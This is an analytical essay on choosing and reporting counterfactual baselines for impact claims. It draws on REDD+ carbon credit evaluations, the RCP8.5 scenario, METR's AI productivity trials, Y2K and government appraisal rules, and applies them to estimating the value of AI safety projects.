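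West, Börner and colleagues, in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), checked 12 projects with a method called synthetic control. For each project, they looked for a weighted mix of unprotected properties that had lost forest at the same rate as the project area before the project began. They then used the mix's later forest loss as the baseline.

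| Hectares lost | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (project starts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Area B | 12 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Synthetic control (half A, half B) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Project area | 10 | 12 | 14 | 8 |

In year 4 the synthetic control lost 10 hectares and the project area lost 8, so the project saved 2. A developer who extended the old trend would have predicted a loss of 16 and claimed to have saved 8. Deforestation slowed everywhere that year, perhaps because of better policing or lower beef prices, and a developer using the trend baseline would credit that slowdown to the project.

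Researchers can test a synthetic control by fitting its weights to the earliest years of data and checking whether it predicts the remaining years before the project. They can also run placebo tests, treating unprotected areas as if they were projects to see how large a gap arises by chance. In Brazil, only one of the 12 projects reduced deforestation, relative to its synthetic control, by more than the placebo tests could explain. The government had cracked down on deforestation after 2004, so baselines that extended the earlier trend made its success look like the projects' impact.

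*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) applied the method in six other countries, none of which had seen a national decline like Brazil's. The projects' own forecasts implied up to 89 million credits. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, only 6.1% of those credits corresponded to real savings, and 68% came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation.

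Verra, which certifies the projects, called both studies "patently unreliable". It objected that the synthetic controls ignored forest type, farming practices and access to markets, and probably included areas under little threat. It also said that it issues credits for verified results, not developers' forecasts. Verification covers the forest that remains standing, but the verified saving still depends on the developer's prediction of how much would have disappeared.

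Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, found that some projects were matched with unsuitable comparison areas. One Congolese project protects dense rainforest, but savanna dominates three of its four comparison areas. When they removed one step in the selection of comparison areas, the results for seven sites reversed. Correcting two calculation errors alone raised the share of forecast savings that were real from 6.1% to 9.8%. Several of these critics work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sits on a Verra advisory group. West used to develop and audit such projects. The critics' objections are good reasons to distrust the result for any single project, but even with their corrected figure, nine tenths of the forecast savings are unsupported.

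A later synthesis largely settled the matter. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. West is a co-author, but four of the six evaluations came from other teams. Deforestation was lower in 36 of the projects than in their comparison areas, so most probably did some good. Together, though, the 44 projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. A typical project had claimed about four times too much, and nine very large projects accounted for much of the remaining excess.

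Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection that global satellite data miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. In the project areas, the global data they used showed more deforestation than the projects had reported. They traced the exaggeration to the developers' choices of reference region and forecasting model. The reference regions were easier to reach than the project areas and had less forest to begin with, and forest in such places is usually cleared faster.

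### Honest mistakes or gaming?

Carbon offset developers could choose among several approved methods for forecasting deforestation. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) applied four of these methods, with different settings, to the same four projects and obtained seven alternative baselines for each project (*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*).

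| Project | Lowest alternative (hectares lost) | Highest alternative | Baseline the developer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |
| DR Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |

On average, the highest alternative baseline was more than 14 times the lowest, even though Verra had approved every method. Of the 28 alternatives, 23 were lower than the baseline the developer had used. If developers had chosen without regard to the result, we would expect their baselines to fall near the middle more often.

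That is evidence of bias, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Some of the differences come from different data. West and colleagues' 2023 study lists innocent explanations, such as developers who extended an alarming deforestation trend in good faith and then had to keep that baseline for ten years. A market can favour high baselines even if every developer is honest, because those who happen to predict more deforestation have more credits to sell. Neither the developers nor the certifiers had a financial reason to correct baselines that were too high.

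AI safety organizations don't sell credits for the risk they reduce, so they have less incentive to choose baselines that exaggerate their impact than sellers of forest carbon credits do. But AI safety also has no equivalent of the satellite records of deforestation that can expose a bad baseline.

### When "business as usual" is the worst case

Climate scientists had a similar dispute about a scenario called RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising steeply and the world warms by nearly 5°C by 2100. Many studies presented it as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because the scenario required an implausible expansion of coal and warming under existing policies was likely to be about 3°C. A policy that held warming to 2°C would avoid about 3°C of warming relative to RCP8.5, but only about 1°C relative to existing policies.

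Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that the scenario remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on high emissions from land use, and that energy forecasters expected fossil-fuel emissions to fall well below those in the scenario. A scenario can fit the past 15 years and still be a poor guide to the next 80, so Hausfather and Peters had the better argument about 2100.

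Their criticism can hold even if everyone acted in good faith. Researchers had a practical reason to use an extreme scenario, since a large change in climate makes effects easier to detect. Others then mistook the results for a prediction. Similarly, an AI safety researcher could study a worst case and a campaigner could then quote it as the default.

RCP8.5 may also have become less likely partly because governments subsidised clean energy. An analyst judging the next climate policy should not use RCP8.5 as the baseline, but one judging all climate policy since 1990 needs a baseline without those subsidies, which would have more than 3°C of warming.

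### People misjudge their own counterfactuals

Baselines can be wrong even when nobody gains from the error. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

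At that rate, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 without it. To believe that AI had saved 20% of the time, a programmer would have to imagine that the task would otherwise have taken 119/0.8 ≈ 149 minutes. The programmers recorded their own times, so their mistake was probably mainly in this imagined baseline, which was about 50% too high. They had also just done roughly half of the tasks without AI, an experience that alumni lack when they say what they would have done without a fellowship.

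Outsiders' predictions were no more accurate. Economists who read a description of the trial expected AI to reduce the time taken by 39%, and machine-learning experts who read it expected a 38% reduction.

The measured slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, and the trial tested AI tools from early 2025. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, reported holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The trial may therefore have missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most.

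That problem grew worse in the next trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI truly saved more time than this, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. It treats the results as very weak evidence of how much AI helps.

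The first trial is therefore a poor guide to what AI does for programmers today, especially since METR has found that research at Anthropic has sped up and thinks AI is the main cause. It is still good evidence that people can be badly wrong about what they would have done otherwise.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about two baselines. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense if people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. AI can let someone build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they might have spent that hour on something more useful.

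METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of added value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

Participants may also underestimate how much a fellowship helped them, for example because they are proud of their own determination. An evaluator who has only the participants' opinions cannot tell which way they err.

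### The forecasts of AI progress were too slow

Forecasters, by contrast, have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants predicted how well the best AI models would score on three benchmarks by mid-2025. Superforecasters assigned average probabilities of about 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that models reached, and experts assigned 21%, 25% and 44%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but AI models reached that standard in July 2025.

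Such errors exaggerate the value of some projects and understate the value of others. Suppose a team had started work in 2022 on a safeguard for AI of that mathematical ability and expected to finish in 2028. The safeguard would have been two years early by the experts' forecast and seven years early by the superforecasters', but it would actually have been three years late. The same forecasts would have made a rough safeguard finished by 2024 seem unnecessarily rushed, even though it would have been ready in time.

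The experts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters on the short-term questions and also gave much higher estimates of extinction risk. Their accuracy is only weak evidence for those higher estimates, because the institute found little relation between people's short-term accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected. The results are therefore better evidence about timelines than about the baseline risk.

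### Who gains from which baseline?

The table sets out which baselines would suit different groups, and whether there is any evidence that they have favoured them.

| Group | Convenient baseline | Evidence of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Companies releasing a model | Competitors would release something equally dangerous | Motive only |
| Safety organisations and their funders | Few others would have done the work | Some, but weak |
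| Advocates of regulation | The risk is high without a new law | Motive only |
| Opponents of regulation | The risk is low, or rivals will carry on regardless | Motive only |

Safety organisations' evaluations suggest that evaluators are often careless about baselines, but they don't show a consistent slant like the one in the carbon market. The talent programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published no comparison groups, and BlueDot claimed more recruits than its own staff's judgement supported. But the Center for AI Safety made a generous assumption about its benchmark scientist, which made the programmes it was assessing look worse.

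Companies can have conflicting motives. When Anthropic estimates how much AI has sped up its research, a high figure may impress investors, but a low one keeps the company below a threshold in its own safety policy. The extra certainty in the public version of its August risk report is evidence about how Anthropic presented its estimate, but it doesn't show that the company picked a convenient baseline.

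Funders can also overestimate the impact of the projects they choose when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten projects would each produce 10 units of benefit, and the errors in their estimates are random, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 17.7 on average, so a funder who picks that project will be disappointed, even though nobody tried to mislead them. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is worst where baselines are most uncertain, and baselines in AI safety are very uncertain. Funders can correct for it by pulling high estimates back towards the average before comparing them.

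### When prevention makes the danger look imaginary

A baseline can also be too low. If people prevent a disaster, others may conclude that there was never much danger. People often call this the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term for a measure that helps a population greatly but each person in it very little.

The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin and other sceptics argued that most of the money was wasted, because countries such as Italy and South Korea, and many small businesses, had prepared much less and also had few problems.

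Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that large software companies had made for everyone. If so, they were a poor comparison group, because the repairs had partly protected them too. There were also real failures, including one in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

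Both sides can be partly right. Outcomes in countries that prepared little are reasonable evidence that the marginal effect was small, meaning that the last and least urgent repairs achieved little. But they don't show the total effect, which depends on what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything.

When precautions work well, the absence of a disaster tells us little about how large the original danger was. Suppose we think the chance of a disaster without precautions was equally likely to be 50% or 5%. If nobody takes precautions and no disaster happens, the probability that the higher figure was correct falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. If precautions remove nine tenths of the risk and no disaster happens, it falls only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.995), or 49%.

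An AI safety organisation can't use the absence of a catastrophe as evidence that it prevented one, because an organisation that achieved nothing could make the same claim. Programmers fixing the Y2K bug in the late 1990s, however, could test what would happen without their repairs by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and watching whether it failed.

### Which tests could AI safety claims pass?

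A company can run something close to the programmers' test on its technical safeguards by attacking the same model with them on and off and comparing how often it gives dangerous help. This works because the company can run both versions, which it can't do with a law or a career. The test measures the effect on attacks the testers thought of, so it is weaker evidence about new ones. Training programmes could instead follow up with the applicants they narrowly rejected.

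Laws and company policies offer fewer comparisons, but they often start at different times in different places, so an analyst can compare early adopters with organisations that will adopt the same policy later. Suppose a reporting rule covers one group of AI companies this year and another next year. This year, the share of models with published safety tests rises from 40% to 70% in the first group and from 35% to 55% in the second. The rule's estimated effect is (70 − 40) − (55 − 35) = 10 percentage points, a third of the first group's 30-point rise.

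In 2023, West and colleagues similarly compared forest projects that were already running with ones that had not yet started, and found no significant average effect. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the second group doesn't change its behaviour early. AI companies may well break the second assumption, because they release the same models everywhere and can anticipate new rules. There are also very few leading developers, and some policies, such as chip export controls, have no suitable comparison.

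Where no comparison group exists, forecasters can estimate the outcome with and without a policy before anyone decides whether to adopt it. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens, but over many decisions evaluators can see whose forecasts are reliable.

Conditional forecasts don't necessarily measure a policy's effect, though. Suppose a law would halve the number of serious AI incidents, from 20 to 10 in a year with an early scare and from 8 to 4 in a year without one. If parliament passes the law only after a scare, accurate forecasters will predict 10 incidents with the law and 8 without it. The law then appears to cause two incidents, although it would prevent ten after a scare. Asking for separate forecasts with and without a scare solves this particular problem, but only if the people writing the questions know to ask about scares.

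Organisations can also record their baselines before they know the results, which stops them from choosing a flattering one afterwards, but the forest projects show that this isn't enough. Their developers recorded baselines in advance and auditors checked them, yet the developers still claimed far too much because they could choose the method and had a reason to want a high number. Swinfield and colleagues welcome newer rules that give the forecasting to independent analysts, but warn that forecasts from past averages can still be wrong by as much as 100%. They would issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest. An AI safety programme could similarly name its comparison group and method in advance, then have someone with no stake in the result measure the baseline later.

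## How should a baseline be chosen and reported?

Governments have written baselines for decades to estimate what a regulation or railway would change before they commit to it. Their officials have found ways to document these forecasts and make them harder to slant, though the officials can't predict how AI will develop.

### What governments and GiveWell ask for

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which US agencies are supposed to follow, tells them to consider using more than one baseline if several are reasonable and the choice would significantly change the result. In *Executive Order 14192* (2025), the Trump administration told the budget office to bring back that version.

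Agencies have often handled baselines badly. When the Mercatus Center graded 72 regulations from 2008 to 2010, their baselines scored 2.4 out of 5 on average. Four scored zero because the agency had no clear baseline, and another 15 scored one because the agency had asserted a baseline without evidence. Agencies may now do less benefit-cost analysis. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Shapiro, 2025) reports that they have formal instructions to ignore it in certain circumstances.

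The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Whittington disagree about how many baselines an analyst should use. The EPA (2017) tells its staff to use several only in a few cases, such as when nobody knows how well companies comply with existing rules, and warns them not to do so lightly because each baseline adds modelling work. Whittington argues that several baselines should be standard, because readers can then see the assumptions and an analyst can't as easily choose a convenient baseline unnoticed. Whittington's advice is better for AI safety, because the EPA makes an exception where no single description of the future is reasonable, and that is the normal situation in this field. The EPA's concern about extra work still applies, since three uncertain inputs with three values each give 27 baselines. An analyst should therefore pick the two or three that would most change the decision.

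British departments have to compare every significant spending proposal with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) stresses that this doesn't mean doing nothing, because companies and public bodies will keep pursuing their aims with the money they have. Analysts must separate "deadweight", which would have happened anyway, from "additionality", which the proposal causes. They should also describe business as usual fairly, because exaggerating or understating its risks makes government action look more or less attractive than it is.

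Unlike business as usual, the "do minimum" option involves taking just enough action to meet the proposal's objectives. Suppose a government wants AI companies to report at least 75% of serious incidents, and they report 40% voluntarily. A simple reporting law would raise this to 80%, and a law with inspectors would raise it to 90%. The law with inspectors adds 50 percentage points compared with business as usual, but only 10 compared with the simple law, which is the do-minimum option. A minister deciding whether to hire inspectors needs the 10-point estimate.

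The UK government also advises against dividing a programme's benefits among its parts. A new railway needs stations, track and signals, and the government considers it neither credible nor useful to assign the signals a share of the railway's value. For existential risk, NunoSempere recommends almost the opposite: reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people the result needed, as a rough approximation of Shapley values. The British rule suits a government that decides on the whole railway at once, but AI safety funders decide separately, so they need some protection against each claiming the whole result.

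GiveWell, which recommends charities, adjusts its estimates for what other funders would have done. It lowers an estimate for "funging" if its grant would probably replace money that a government or another donor would have spent on the same programme. It raises an estimate for "leverage" if the grant would lead others to spend more. Suppose a grant buys 200 units of benefit, and there is a 40% chance that a government would otherwise have paid. If the government would have paid, the grant frees its money for uses that do half as much good, so the gain is 100 units. The expected gain is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160 units.

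The same adjustment would help small donors to AI safety. If a large funder such as Coefficient Giving would have paid for a project anyway, a donor who pays first frees the large funder's money for other uses. The donor's impact is then whatever that money achieves, which could be almost as good as the project itself or much worse.

### How far AI safety organisations meet these standards

The Center for AI Safety has published all its code, which lets readers see that its very large estimate for the conference social depends on a small assumed shift in relevance. But the sensitivity plot in its overview varies the discount rate, not what participants would have done without the programme. The programmes for professionals keep the same order at every discount rate, but this doesn't test the baseline. The metric also gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so a programme that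 trained them would score zero under any baseline.

Rethink Priorities' tool lets users change more of the assumptions. They can enter their own forecast of existential risk for each year over the coming millennia, and a range instead of a single number for most other inputs. The tool also simulates failure, so users can see how likely their money is to achieve nothing. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, 30% of the runs record no benefit or even harm.

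The tool draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that correlations between inputs could reverse its results. If safety projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value might be massively negative. An analyst could add such a correlation, but nobody has good data on it.

Figures from such models are also easy to misreport. NunoSempere quotes default values from the tool as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, or $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If it means a share of the baseline risk, the cost is even higher. Neither reading gives the quoted cost per basis point, so a reader would have to check the model to find the error.

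Anthropic's rules for marginal-risk arguments are the closest thing in a company safety framework to a reporting standard for baselines. They apply if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. It must then disclose four things:

- what it knows about how competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own
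- how those comparisons affected its assessment of risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing further
- what it did to warn the public and press for regulation

The second item is especially useful because it lets readers see how much of the decision depends on the baseline being right. The fourth is unusual but sensible, since a company that calls a risk unavoidable should have to show that it tried to get others to avoid it.

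### What outsiders still can't check

Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high enough for these rules to apply. It also decides whether the marginal argument plays a "major role", which determines whether the board and the trust have to approve the report.

Anthropic may redact the public report to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees see the full version. An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic's leaders, its board or the trust judge the report to be significantly redacted. The trust can ask for a review at other times, but that review may be private. Anthropic also pays for a yearly check of whether it followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

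Even a reviewer with full access to Anthropic's documents could not properly check a marginal-risk argument, because the baseline depends on what OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers would do if Anthropic held back. The evidence about that is inside those companies. A regulator or evaluator with access to several developers could compare their plans, but it still couldn't be sure how they would react.

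Outsiders can't properly check claims about training programmes either, without data on rejected applicants or the evaluations that large funders keep private.

### A short reporting standard

Anyone who publishes an estimate of impact could meet the following standard in about a page.

1. Date the baseline. Leading forecasts of AI moved by more than a year during 2026, so readers need to know which forecasts the analyst had.
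2. Say whose actions it holds fixed. A marginal-risk estimate can go from zero to several percentage points if competitors would follow a company's example.
3. Say whether it includes expected safety work. If it does and readers think it doesn't, they may credit the same work twice, or cut the budget that the forecast depended on.
4. Show the result under at least two rival defaults, one of which a critic of the project would accept. Otherwise an analyst can choose a second default that differs only where it doesn't matter.
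5. Report the total risk with and without the project as well as the difference. The UK government recommends absolute figures for a similar reason, since people can't judge business as usual if the analyst has set it to zero.
6. Name a date or an event that will prompt a revision. The developers of forest carbon projects could keep a bad baseline for ten years.

Funders could make the fourth item easier by publishing two or three standard defaults. Whittington complains that US agencies have too much freedom to choose their own assumptions about economic growth, technology and climate, and AI safety organisations have at least as much. Shared defaults would make their estimates comparable, but any error in the defaults would affect every estimate, so organisations should be free to add their own.

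To meet the standard, the team developing a method to detect when an AI system is lying, which would remove 0.1% of the risk, might date its baseline December 2026. It would assume that AI companies keep to their announced plans and that all other safety work goes ahead, so p would be the risk if only this method were missing. The team would revise the estimate in June 2027, or sooner if another group announced a similar project.

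| Default | p | q | Risk without the team | Risk with the team | Reduction (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation contains most dangers | 1% | 0.5 | 0.9995% | 0.9990% | 5 |
| Serious danger, with few people working on it | 10% | 0.5 | 9.995% | 9.990% | 50 |
| Serious danger, and an early accident attracts many researchers | 10% | 0.9 | 9.991% | 9.990% | 10 |
| Severe danger, with many researchers | 50% | 0.9 | 49.955% | 49.950% | 50 |

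The second and fourth defaults give the same reduction, although total risk is five times as high under one as under the other. Two funders could agree that the project reduces risk by 50 in a million without noticing that they disagree about nearly everything else. The columns of total risk also show that almost all of the risk remains under every default.

### Working backwards from the decision

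Often nobody can say what p and q are, but a funder can say how large a reduction would justify the grant. The UK government asks analysts to calculate "switching values", the values at which an option would stop being worth the money. Calculating them is also called break-even analysis.

Suppose the funder wants a reduction of at least 1 in 100,000. With f at 0.1%, the condition is

0.001 × p × (1 − q) ≥ 0.00001,

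so p × (1 − q) must be at least 1%. At a baseline risk of 10%, the project passes if replaceability is no more than 90%. At 50% it can be as high as 98%, and at 2% it can't exceed 50%. At 1%, the project passes only if nobody else would ever do the work.

A funder who thinks p is about 10% only needs to know whether q is above 0.9. This is hard to judge, but easier than estimating q precisely, because the project passes whether q is 0.3 or 0.6. If q seems to be near 0.9, the funder should look for particular groups that could do the work and ask about their plans.

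Break-even analysis also shows how sensitive the result is to f. At a baseline risk of 10%, if the method would remove 0.05% of the risk instead of 0.1%, the project breaks even only if replaceability is at most 80%. If it would remove only 0.01%, the project breaks even only if nobody else would do it. A funder who can't confidently estimate f to within a factor of ten can't determine whether the project breaks even just by improving the baseline.

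### Do these numbers give false precision?

A reduction of "10 in a million" is the product of three guesses, not a measurement. Rethink Priorities makes this criticism of its own tool. Users who enter a range for an unknown quantity may feel that they have accounted for their ignorance, when they have only replaced it with a somewhat arbitrary distribution. That choice matters because, in some cases, much of the expected value came from results too rare and extreme to fit on the tool's charts.

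This is a good reason to publish ranges and round numbers, and to report several defaults separately instead of averaging them, but the numbers should still be included. A funder who calls a project "highly impactful" has also assumed something about p and q, and readers can't correct that assumption unless it is stated. One reason the Center for AI Safety gives for building explicit models is that two organisations can use them to find which assumption they disagree about.

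Many decisions also need only a rough figure. NunoSempere proposes that funders should be eager to pay up to about $5.4 million per basis point of existential risk reduced, and should reject anything above about $3 billion per basis point. If the detection method costs $1 million, its cost per basis point is between $2 million and $20 million under the four defaults in the table. That cost meets the lower threshold under two of the defaults and is far below the upper threshold under all four, so the funder can at least rule out gross waste.

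But the lower threshold also depends on the baseline risk. NunoSempere calculates this threshold by dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk. If nearly all that risk comes from AI, doubling p halves both the threshold and the project's cost per basis point, so the baseline risk cancels out. The project then meets the threshold if it removes a larger share of the risk than the share of the money it uses. At a replaceability of 0.5, it removes 0.05% of the risk, so $1 million is a good price if the community has more than $2 billion to spend. At 0.9, it removes 0.01%, and the community would need more than $10 billion. A funder who kept the threshold fixed at $5.4 million while changing p would reject the project in the lowest-risk scenario for no good reason.

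### What if no baseline is good enough?

Ranges and round numbers don't solve a deeper problem, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes in *Cluelessness* (2016). Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of our actions. Giving a stranger directions might change whom they meet and eventually cause or prevent a war, but we have no reason to expect one more than the other, so we can reasonably ignore both. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them, so it may be a mistake to settle on any single set of probabilities.

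Much AI safety work seems to be in the second position. The detection method might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also help companies sell more powerful AI sooner. Suppose, as before, that this adds 20 in a million to the risk. Another group developing the method would presumably cause the same harm, so replaceability shrinks the benefit and the harm by the same proportion and can't change which is larger. The project does more good than harm only if 0.001 × p is greater than 0.00002, so p must be above 2%. The superforecasters' median was well below that, and the AI researchers' was above it. The 20-in-a-million figure is also a guess, and if it could be anything from 0 to 200 in a million, the break-even risk could be anything from 0 to 20%.

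One reply is to look for a version of the project that does some good under every default. For example, the team could share its method only with companies' safety staff. Suppose this version removes 0.06% of the risk and adds a risk of only 2 in a million. The table shows the net reduction in risk per million, ignoring replaceability.

| Baseline risk | Publish the method | Share it only with safety staff |
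|---|---|---|
| 1% | −10 | 4 |
| 10% | 80 | 58 |
| 50% | 480 | 298 |

A cautious funder can support the restricted version without deciding which baseline is right. But this caution means giving up some expected benefit, and the loss is largest where the danger is greatest. A funder who thought the risk was either 1% or 10%, and was willing to average over the two, would prefer the restricted version only if they thought the 1% risk was more than about 61% likely.

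Some projects have no version that helps under every default, so a funder who acted only on robust benefits would reject them. But refusing a grant also has distant effects that nobody can foresee. Greaves's problem therefore applies to every option, including business as usual.

A funder in this position can still work out which unknown is most useful to resolve. Suppose p, the probability of catastrophe, is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and publishing adds 20 in a million to the risk. The expected gain from publishing is 35 in a million. A funder who learned p first would not publish if it were 1%, which would raise the expected gain by only 5, to 40. Now suppose p is 10%, and publishing is equally likely to add nothing or 200 in a million to the risk. The expected gain from publishing is zero, but a funder who first learned which was true would publish only if it added nothing, for an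 expected gain of 50. The team should therefore spend less time debating the probability of catastrophe and more time asking AI companies what they would do with the method.
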